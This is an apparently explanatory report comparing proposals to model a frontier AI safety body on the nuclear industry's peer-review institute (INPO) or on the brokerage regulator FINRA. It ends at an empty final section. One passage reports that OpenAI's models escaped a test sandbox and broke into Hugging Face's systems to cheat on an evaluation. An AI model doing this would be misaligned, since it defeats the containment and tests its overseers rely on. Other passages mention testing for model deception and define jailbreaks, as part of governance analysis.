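# Proposals for a nuclear-style peer-review institute among frontier AI developers

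## How the nuclear industry's institute reviews its members

A peer-review institute is a body that competing firms own and pay for, and that sends teams of experts to inspect each firm's safety practice against shared criteria. The inspectors are called peers because many of them do the same job as the people they are watching, but at a different company. Unlike academic referees, who read a manuscript, they visit the workplace and watch the work. Several writers have proposed such an institute for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, but none exists. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own standards body, modelled on the self-regulator for US brokerage firms. The peer-review proposals instead draw on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in December 1979, nine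 months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### From the accident to the institute

The accident began in the early hours of 28 March 1979 at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply that would have replaced it, and part of the reactor core melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. That October the Kemeny Commission told the industry that it "must dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations". The commissioners wanted a new regulator with strict standards. They also held that meeting a regulator's requirements does not guarantee safety, and that the industry should therefore "set and police its own standards of excellence".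 This meant writing standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures, having plants' performance independently evaluated, and systematically collecting operating experience so that every plant would learn of trouble at any other.

The utilities began planning INPO before they received this advice, although popular accounts say the advice led to its creation. Four industry associations announced plans for a national institute on 28 June, three months after the accident, according to Mattson (1979), *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, a memorandum to the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The Kemeny Commission referred to the "recently created" institute as one body that could carry out its programme. The industry's own *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear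 Power Operations* already included benchmarks of excellence and independent evaluations among the institute's tasks. The inquiry added a public endorsement and presumably some pressure to go through with the plan.

In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, gave the usual explanation for why utilities submit to these reviews: "The industry knows we sink or swim together." A second bad accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for every utility. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in a passage that appears in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, likewise attributed INPO's founding to the industry's self-interest, because an industry's reputation can depend on its lowest-performing members.

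INPO is a non-profit company in Atlanta. In January 2025 it described its organisation and methods in a chapter for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it, 22 in all. Their dues, based on how many sites and reactors each has, supply most of its budget of about $110 million. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies, so the people who run the inspected companies also direct the inspectorate. An advisory council of outside scientists, educators and business people is meant to offset this. Despite directing INPO, the member companies have given it considerable authority over themselves.

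### One evaluation, step by step

INPO evaluates plants against a written standard called the performance objectives and criteria. Each objective is an outcome that a well-run plant achieves, and reviewers use the criteria under it to judge whether the plant is achieving it. The current set covers 15 areas. Some correspond to departments, such as maintenance, chemistry or fire protection, and others involve several departments, such as equipment reliability or the use of lessons from events elsewhere. INPO writes the criteria with the industry's help but does not adjust them for individual utilities. If a labour agreement conflicts with a criterion, for example, the utility has to resolve the problem.

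The criteria are intentionally more demanding than the law. An NRC inspector checks for compliance with federal standards in specific areas, while an INPO team judges more broadly how well the plant runs compared with the best practice known to INPO's members. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Its 2011 report found that INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its own reports as checklists. The choice of reviewers matters because much is left to their judgement.

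Each plant has a full peer review roughly every four years, with a smaller visit at the midpoint. The full reviews follow the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a similar body that operators worldwide set up after the Chernobyl accident.

A full review team has historically had 18 to 25 members. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission described a team of about 20 in three roughly equal parts: permanent INPO inspectors, employees on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and peers lent by utilities for that one inspection. These peers could not come from the utility under review. The system depends on a steady supply of reviewers on loan, known as seconded reviewers. INPO expected its members to lend about 650 peers for short assignments in 2025, against a permanent staff of about 305. Seconded reviewers bring current knowledge of the work, which career inspectors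 gradually lose. They also return to their own companies having seen how another company handles similar problems.

The midpoint visit is lighter, with a core team of only four people: the INPO employee who follows the plant between visits, a specialist in organisational effectiveness, a representative for the closing meeting and one peer from the industry. INPO enlarges the team or changes its scope according to the plant's performance. It adopted this arrangement in 2021, after deciding that a uniform inspection no longer suited an industry in which most plants were doing well.

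When the Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO, a full evaluation took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks analysing data the plant had sent in advance, which gave it a fair idea of where to look. It then spent two weeks on site, a week on internal review and writing, and perhaps another going through the results with INPO's president. More than half the work therefore took place away from the plant, though the details may have changed since.

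On site, the reviewers watch people work. They put operating crews through simulated emergencies and observe how the crews and their trainers respond. Where they can, they attend start-ups, shutdowns, refuelling outages and fire drills, and INPO sends observers ahead of the main visit to see the plant when its workload is heavy. They also talk to staff, examine the plant's internal quality checks and assess its safety culture, the industry's term for the values and behaviour that put safety ahead of other aims. Documents alone would show little of this, because a utility can write a good emergency procedure that its crews have never managed to follow.

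When the team finds a large enough gap between practice and standard, it writes an "area for improvement". In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview for the American Nuclear Society's magazine, INPO executive vice president Jeff Place explained that this formally records the gap and its causes, and that INPO then works with the plant to make sure the right actions follow. The midpoint visits use a softer term, "areas of concern". INPO expects its members to address every area for improvement, and the members expect INPO to verify that they have.

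The team also gives the plant as a whole a single grade from 1, the best, to 5. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, about 40 percent of the grades were 1s, another 40 to 50 percent were 2s, and the remaining 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s, and the commissioners understood that grade to trigger a shutdown. The same grade can reflect different levels of safety in different years. INPO once told the US Senate that 31 plants, then a record, were in the top category, and that the performance needed to get there had risen over the years.

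At the end of the review, the utility's chief executive hears the results in person at an exit meeting. The team often also shares impressions it could not document, hoping the company will deal with a problem before it affects performance. The utility then receives a written report, which it may not distribute outside its own organisation. INPO defends this secrecy by arguing that plant staff speak frankly because they trust that the information will stay private and be used to improve the plant. It also asks members to keep its documents out of litigation and not to use what they learn for competitive advantage.

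Competitors do not see the details of a plant's evaluation, but their chief executives learn its grade. When an event at one plant holds a lesson for the others, INPO circulates a report on it. The most serious reports contain recommendations that every member must follow, and the next team to visit a plant checks whether they have taken effect there. The public sees neither the grades nor the reports.

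A plant can deteriorate significantly in the two years between visits, so since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants continuously. Members send in operating data every month. An INPO employee who follows about six plants looks for early signs of trouble, discusses them with each plant's managers and sends the managers a written summary twice a quarter. INPO sorts plants by how much attention they need, from routine contact up to a recovery plan with outside help. Just under 70 percent of plants were in the lightest category when Place spoke to Gallier in January 2026, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. INPO also reviews corporate head offices every six years, on the view that executives far from the reactor strongly influence how safely it runs.

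### What gives the findings force

INPO cannot fine anyone or revoke a licence. It relies first on embarrassing executives in front of their peers. Every year, usually in November, the chief executives of the member utilities gather for a conference, where INPO's president meets them privately and reveals every site's grade. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, an executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and those with low grades typically told the others how they were addressing the causes. Morris told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors and was less sure about its coal-fired units. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said. He and other executives credit INPO with much of the industry's improvement since 1979, but they are satisfied members, and their testimony cannot replace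 a comparison.

If a utility does not respond, INPO's policy is for its chief executive to raise the matter with the utility's chief executive, then if necessary with the utility's board of directors. As a last resort, INPO may suspend the utility's membership. Members also have some financial incentive to respond, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives the evaluation reports and the results affect members' premiums.

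The NRC backs this system with legal powers that INPO lacks. INPO does not advise the government, and NRC staff may observe an evaluation only if the member agrees. Confidentiality is limited, however, when INPO finds something that the law requires a utility to report. It alerts the company's managers so that they can report it themselves, and if they have not reported a breach of federal regulations, INPO undertakes to make sure the NRC hears of it. The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects, which avoids collecting the same figures twice. A board with a majority of members from outside the utilities accredits each company's training programmes, and Place told Gallier that this is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to NRC regulation. The NRC checks each year that the accreditation process still meets the intent of the NRC's training rule.

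A utility that ignores its peers therefore still has to face a regulator, and one that satisfies the regulator still has to face its peers. An AI version of the institute would need some counterpart to each of these parts:

1. a reason to exist that is strong enough to bring rivals together;
2. members, among them the developers whose failures would do the others most harm;
3. criteria that describe good safety practice well enough for a reviewer to apply them;
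4. reviewers who know the work and have access to it;
5. consequences for a member that does badly and does not improve;
6. a public authority, with powers of its own, behind the whole arrangement.

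## What has been proposed for AI, and by whom

At least two writers have named INPO as a model for AI: David Victor in September 2026 and Akhil Bhardwaj the following month. Both wrote short opinion pieces, and neither specifies all six of these parts. Most of the institutional detail comes from people who prefer another kind of body, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which writes and enforces rules for its own industry. A supervised SRO does this under a government agency's oversight. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

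### Proposals that name INPO

Victor is a professor of innovation and public policy at the University of California, San Diego. Writing in the Los Angeles Times, he disclosed that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the institute well but has some stake in its reputation. He separates two jobs that people tend to lump together as regulation. The first is to learn what the new risks are and how to avoid the worst of them. The second is to impose binding rules and penalise firms that break them. INPO does the first, and Victor admires it for never having confused the two. He thinks AI executives who call for regulation or a slowdown also mean the first. Some firms, and apparently the Trump administration, dread the second so much that they reject any intervention, though a body that did only the first would presumably alarm them less.

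He would start with as small a group as possible, the big firms working inside the United States, and expand from there. Since a few companies control most of the frontier market, a small consortium could cover most of it. But he expects the effort to fail unless every large developer takes part.

Victor attributes INPO's success to the industry supplying its best experts, because reviewers who do not know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". According to Gallier, INPO has about 60 people on loan from the industry, in addition to the peers who join single inspections. Victor doubts that AI companies would lend key employees or risk their trade secrets. He would instead hire engineers who already worry about keeping AI under control, and pay them enough to stay. But permanent staff would not take lessons back to a home company, as INPO's borrowed reviewers do.

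Victor's proposal does not specify who would pay, what criteria reviewers would apply or what would happen to a company that did badly. Leaving out penalties fits the emphasis on learning, but INPO also relies on pressure from peers and on the federal regulator behind it. Victor recognises that other self-regulating industries act partly because they fear that government will otherwise impose something more onerous. He suspects that the US government can no longer make that threat credibly, whoever is president, so he doubts that AI has one of the main supports of the nuclear arrangement he recommends. He says the big AI firms will have to build the consortium themselves, but concedes that fierce competition leaves any such scheme vulnerable to firms that delay.

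Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, bases his argument on the reputation that AI firms share. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he calls the leading firms "hostages of one another". If one races ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow, and if one causes a serious accident, the public may turn against them all. He attributes the fall in American support for nuclear energy, from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, to the Three Mile Island accident. The 1977 figure predates the accident by two years, so other causes may have contributed.

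Bhardwaj suggests that competitors evaluate one another's frontier models before deployment, share safety information through secure channels and agree on red lines around certain capabilities. Independent third parties would audit whether the companies complied. Governments would push for mandatory reporting, independent evaluation and legal backstops, acting as a "background enforcer". He accepts that industry-led governance can turn into a cartel or a public-relations exercise, and says that private coordination works only inside a wider system of transparency and public authority. He does not say who would pay or what penalty a company would face for crossing a red line.

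Evaluating models before deployment differs from what INPO does, which is to review working plants rather than approve reactors before they go on sale. A company could submit a well-behaved model for testing and still have poor security, or employees who are afraid to report problems. INPO's reviewers look for organizational weaknesses like these, but most of the AI proposals concentrate on the model.

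### Peer review without an institute

Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a frontier developer, wants rivals to test one another's models and sees no need for an institution to organise it. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the first version of his proposal in July. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and competitors would get a week or two to test each new model before its release. Government would act only when a company had flagged a problem that the developer was not working to fix. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can tell whether a model is fit for release.

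At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in mid-September, he added that each company would run its own safety tests on the others' models. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* lists his proposed participants as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies. It also reports that he admitted xAI's rivals had not accepted the idea.

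Musk argues that developers stop seeing their own mistakes, as authors do when they proofread their own books. A developer that tunes a model against its own tests may also end up with one that has only learned to pass them. Several teams with different tests should catch more. Companies might fear that competitors would use the access to copy their models. 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* reports Musk's reply that any attempt would show up in the testing logs. If a developer left a problem unsolved, its rivals could announce their concerns. According to *إيلون ماسك يقترح إطارا لسلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the Arabic-language news site خبرني, Musk thinks this would expose the developer to enormous legal liability. This sanction is harsher than anything INPO does routinely, and the companies able to impose it would profit from a competitor's delay.

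Musk cited the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, as evidence of the danger. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an internal evaluation. A rival with early access to the models might have noticed a tendency to behave this way. But OpenAI had also failed to contain the models. To find that weakness in advance, a reviewer would have had to examine how the company ran its tests, which a week of access to a finished model does not allow.

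### How common the nuclear comparison is

Writers on AI governance have often drawn on nuclear history, though much of this borrowing concerns weapons and treaties. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into early governance of new technologies, international security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. INPO would belong in the last group, as would Trout's 2024 paper on nuclear liability and insurance. Her examples of search terms include arms control and the International Atomic Energy Agency but not INPO, so the review doesn't reliably show how many people had proposed an INPO for AI before Victor did.

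In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an April article for the legal publication Lawfare, Thomas (2026) mentions the nuclear institute in passing, as an unsupervised self-regulatory organization that the industry created after regulation and insurance had failed to prevent Three Mile Island. In the earlier debate about an INPO for oil drilling, Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the Deepwater Horizon commission, told Claims Journal that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

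Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity, because researchers can still take concepts from nuclear history, learn what is unlikely to work and discuss ambitious ideas more easily. She accepts that copying a policy directly requires a closer match. Victor and Bhardwaj want AI companies to reproduce much of an actual institution, so her defence supports them less than it supports most of the writers in her review.

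### The brokerage model

FINRA relies on compulsion more than INPO does. Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, explains how it works in his April article. Every US brokerage firm must join to trade securities, and more than 3,000 have. Their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA writes the rules for their conduct, on matters from record-keeping to fraud. A minor rule change takes effect at once, and the public then has 60 days to comment and the SEC 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale revision first goes through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

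Google was the first frontier developer to adopt the idea. On 25 June 2026 Kent Walker (2026), its president of global affairs, called for an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify independent, voluntary audits. The accompanying white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, calls it a frontier AI regulatory organisation and lists FINRA, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (the power grid's self-regulatory organisation) and state bar associations among its precedents.

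Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He says the problem is that an intense commercial and geopolitical race is pushing AI ahead faster than anyone can understand it. He wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power.

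The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier lab, wherever it was based and whether or not it released its models openly. Start-ups and academics with weaker models would be exempt. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter or so at first. Developers would help write the early ones, but the body should eventually create tests they have not seen, since a developer can train a model to do well on a test it knows.

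Participation would be voluntary at first. Frontier labs would share each model with the body up to 30 days before release, and the body would encourage them to publish technical details, vet key personnel and spend enough on safety research. Once the testing had proved effective, models would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped it would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body with a similar structure, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

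The plan has two main gaps. First, Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had proved effective enough to make passing them a condition of sale. The scheme would be voluntary until then, so a lab could apparently release a model that had done badly. Second, the standards body would set the benchmarks that determine its own membership, so the largest developers could set them to suit themselves if they had much influence over it.

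Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan for an industry body with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

The Trump administration was considering a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop. Public details come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose story Claims Journal republished in July. They described an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models and report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

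The plan was a response to complaints about improvised federal action. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. The new plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled hacking a larger part in setting safety standards. Bloomberg could not establish which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

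The SEC is an odd supervisor for AI. Its explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them would help explain the choice, but Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) goes too far in calling it the only federal agency with that authority. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the grid's SRO, and Thomas adds that Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading and horse racing, so Congress could give the role to an agency that knows more about AI.

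### Designs for a supervised body

Thomas has published the most detailed designs, one in April and another in July. He starts by arguing that a company that spends more time on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. No company can escape this competitive pressure alone, but all of them could if the same binding rules applied to every competitor. Government would struggle to write such rules without help, because the companies hold most of the relevant knowledge and the technology changes faster than the law. Thomas adds that some possible harms would be irreversible, so the rules must take effect before a dangerous model reaches the public.

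His April design would turn the Frontier Model Forum, through which several leading developers share safety practice, into the industry's SRO. Congress would create a new agency to recognise and supervise it. Every company above a certain size, perhaps measured by computing power, revenue and research spending, would have to join. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and members' fees would cover all the SRO's costs. The SRO could require, for example, a minimum period of testing before release or a minimum share of revenue for safety. A company that broke the rules could face a fine, the suspension of its model or, in extreme cases, a ban on operating.

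By July, Thomas had changed several of these arrangements. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, again for Lawfare, Thomas (2026) makes membership compulsory for anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. He expects a capability test to replace this threshold, because the scale of training only indirectly measures what a model can do. Unlike Hassabis, he would have the government supervisor set the threshold, because established companies would have an interest in manipulating it. Foreign developers would have to comply with the rules but could not vote on them.

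The board would change as well. Member companies would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company had a seat by right, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. Thomas relies on the board for independence because US presidents can now remove the heads of formerly independent agencies at will, but could not remove the governors of a private non-profit. Funding would come from a levy on computing providers, which would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution.

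Thomas would build the supervisor on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. He argues that the SEC has unmatched experience with SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Every SRO rule would need the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. Without that threat, Thomas expects the industry to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

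Enforcement in this design resembles an INPO review more closely than anything in Hassabis's plan does. Examiners would audit a developer's practices, from the selection of training data to the monitoring of released models. Models that the developer used only internally would also need to pass safety tests, a requirement that might have brought the Hugging Face models under review. If the developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy, and formal hearings would be rare. The SRO would impose lighter measures, such as extra testing or closer monitoring, and leave major violations to the supervisor, which could suspend a model or levy a substantial fine.

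Amodei prefers a federal agency, which raises the question of why Congress should use a private body instead. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same advantages: industry funding, faster procedures and the freedom to pay engineers about $1 million a year. He does not believe it would, because he says it has never given a regulator all three together but has repeatedly given them to SROs. His argument rests on how Congress has behaved, and would lose its force if lawmakers became willing to fund and staff an AI agency properly.

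Joseph Hoefer, of the public-affairs firm Monument Advocacy, proposed a private body with tighter limits in the Washington Examiner (*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 3 September 2026). It could test models, investigate failures and recommend action, but a federal supervisor would make the final decision on whether a company could build, release or sell a model. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case on its merits, and FINRA changed its rules. Drawing partly on that case, Hoefer would have the supervisor review serious sanctions before they took effect. Membership would be voluntary at first. If Congress later made it compulsory, the scheme would expire after five years unless lawmakers renewed it.

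### How the two models differ

INPO gives confidential ratings and advice, whereas FINRA writes binding rules and punishes members that break them. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney points out that the utilities founded INPO without legislation or an executive order. Membership is voluntary in theory, but he says a US plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Even so, Camacho (2026) reported in April, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining. Brokerage firms, by contrast, cannot trade without joining FINRA. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, whereas company chief executives direct INPO.

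In one of Thomas's examples, a new model scores above a danger threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under his SRO's rules, the developer would have to submit the results of further safety tests before releasing the model. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to make the model safer or hold it back. If it released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend and fine the developer.

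An INPO-style team would ask why the developer had not caught the problem sooner, whether the right people had heard about it and what other companies had done in similar cases. It would record the weakness in a private report, lower the developer's grade and check later whether anything had changed. It could not stop the release, so its influence would depend on the developer's executives caring what their peers thought, or on someone else having the power to intervene.

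INPO's approach has an advantage in finding problems, if confidentiality makes people as frank as INPO believes. Employees of an AI company would have reason to be more guarded with an examiner who could take their product off the market. INPO's standards can also be more ambitious. A rule enforced by fines must be precise enough for a company to know whether it has broken it and for a judge to uphold the finding on appeal. INPO's criteria leave more to expert judgement, which may suit a field where good practice is still changing quickly.

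An industry can have both, as the nuclear industry does, and Bhardwaj describes peer review as a layer between voluntary promises and legislation. Combining the two jobs in one organisation is harder, because the threat of punishment may discourage the frankness that learning depends on. Thomas partly addresses this problem by separating enforcement staff from test designers and by trying to settle disputes before punishing anyone, but his examiners would still work for the body that imposes the sanctions. Victor's institute would avoid that conflict, but a company that ignored its findings might have little to fear unless government regained the will to act.

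The table compares the proposals, with a blank wherever the author or the reporting does not specify a point.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Who joins | What reviewers examine | Who pays | What follows a bad result | What government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor, Los Angeles Times | Firms need to learn about new risks, and one firm's failure could discredit all | A few big firms working in the US, then others | Risks, perhaps differently for open and closed models | | | Should pose a credible threat of intervention, which Victor thinks is missing |
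| Bhardwaj, Live Science | One firm's recklessness endangers the others | The handful of leading firms | Models before deployment, and compliance with agreed red lines | | | Requires reporting and acts as background enforcer |
| Musk, in Quiroz-Gutierrez and La Tercera | Developers assess their own models | Five US companies and three or four Chinese ones | Models before release, using rivals' tests | | Rivals raise the alarm publicly | Steps in if a developer is not addressing a flagged problem |
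| Hassabis | The race is outpacing understanding of the technology | Labs whose models pass benchmark thresholds | Models, for dangerous abilities and deception | Mostly industry | Later, no release in the US market | Oversees the body and helps with testing |
| Bessent plan, in Claims Journal | Federal intervention has been improvised | | Safety of AI models | | | The SEC receives the body's reports |
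| Thomas, April | Competition weakens safety, and regulators lack knowledge and speed | All companies above a size threshold | Safety tests and compliance with the body's rules | Member companies | Fines, suspension of a model or a ban on operating | A new agency has the final say on rules and enforcement |
| Thomas, July | The same, along with improvised federal intervention | Developers with models trained above 10²⁶ operations; foreign firms comply without a vote | Company practice throughout a model's life, and models, including internal ones | Computing providers, through a levy | An agreed remedy first, then extra testing or monitoring; suspension or fines for major violations | A supervisor built from CAISI approves rules, hears appeals and can act itself |
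| Hoefer, Washington Examiner | Federal rulemaking is slow and state laws keep changing | Frontier developers only, voluntarily at first | Models and failures | Member companies | The body recommends action, and the supervisor reviews serious sanctions first | A supervisor, perhaps the Commerce Department, has the final word; any compulsory scheme expires after five years unless Congress renews it |

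## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority as starting points

Frontier developers already share one safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them are planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). If either could take on peer review, nobody would have to found a new institute. The Forum has members and funding and has operated for three years, but it does not inspect anyone. SAFA would have a larger role, but it is still a plan, and most public information about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information.

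### What the Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance technical evaluations and develop a public library of solutions. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported that they also called on other companies to join. Amazon and Meta later joined, and the Forum's *Membership* page listed all six companies in June 2025. In August 2026 the Forum's home page named only the four founders, but this does not by itself show that Amazon or Meta had left. According to Thomas, xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Forum in April 2026.

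The Forum reviews a company's safety practices when it applies to join. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge their risks and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also show that it assesses models throughout their life, that an assessment can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research. It commits to help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. An INPO reviewer would ask some of the same questions, but the Forum's published criteria include no later check on whether a member still does what it described in its application.

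Forum members mostly work together on written guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes four workstreams: biological risk, cyber risk, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks in which companies set out how they will manage the most severe risks. The biology group has described an emerging consensus on when a model's abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. It has also proposed sorting safety test results into three tiers, which would be public, limited to trusted experts, or private. The frameworks group has written technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors.

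An institute could draw on these reports for its criteria, but the Forum did not write them for that purpose. It presents its report on capability assessments as a snapshot of current practice in a rapidly changing science. The report describes what companies do, but an INPO reviewer also needs to know what a good company should be achieving and which signs show that it is.

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million venture with philanthropic partners. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, developed a 322-question test that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The Forum has managed the fund directly since the fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025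 that it was closing. The Forum's experience with the fund would be useful to an institute that needed to commission new tests, although a test like SecureBio's evaluates a model and not the company that built it.

### How the Forum compares with INPO

The Forum comes closest to INPO in the way its members share information. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to make it easier to exchange warnings about problems unique to frontier AI. It covers:

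- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to bypass its safeguards) or poisoned training data;
- threats, such as an attacker trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it;
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at hacking, knowledge of how to make weapons, or the ability to act autonomously.

The agreement covers models and the people who attack them, which is a narrower focus than that of INPO's reports on events at nuclear plants. The ability of OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face was clearly a capability of concern. The faults in how OpenAI had set up and supervised the test fit the three categories less well, although other labs could have learned more from them. The annual report contains no figures on how much members have shared and no mention of a duty to act on a warning.

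The two organisations otherwise have little in common. The Forum's documents describe no visits to members, no grades, no follow-up on weaknesses and no penalties. A member that ignored all the Forum's guidance would apparently face no consequence within the Forum unless other members pressed it informally.

The Forum would also need far more money to run reviews. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, compared with INPO's budget of about $110 million. The 2025 figure is half a million dollars for each of the Forum's six members, while INPO's budget is about $5 million for each of its 22. The annual report gives no staff numbers.

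Who sits on the board may matter as much as the budget. INPO's directors are chief executives, whereas the Forum's are mostly policy specialists. The annual report lists OpenAI's head of national security policy, Anthropic's head of global affairs, and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs as their companies' representatives. These senior staff presumably do not run the teams that train and test models, and they could not order those teams to change how they work.

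### How the plan for SAFA arose

SAFA grew out of Hassabis's July proposal for a self-regulator modelled on FINRA. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first hoped to set it up with the federal government. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly objected. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. Both accounts rely on The Information's unnamed sources, and they are compatible, since the two executives may have swayed officials.

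The White House then reportedly told the three labs to find consensus within the industry before the government would get involved. This is difficult when two of the industry's most powerful executives oppose the idea. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The labs decided to go ahead without industry consensus or the government, though some of their representatives still hope for federal involvement later.

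OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information had already described private discussions among the three. Summarizing that story, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) suggested that the body might set checkpoints for developers to pass as their models became more powerful.

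OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in San Francisco the same day that accidents were unavoidable with any new technology and that he wanted "a great culture of transparent reporting about them" (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA). He thought the industry might avoid catastrophic accidents if it learned quickly from small ones. INPO works on much the same theory, although it keeps its reports from the public.

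### What SAFA would do

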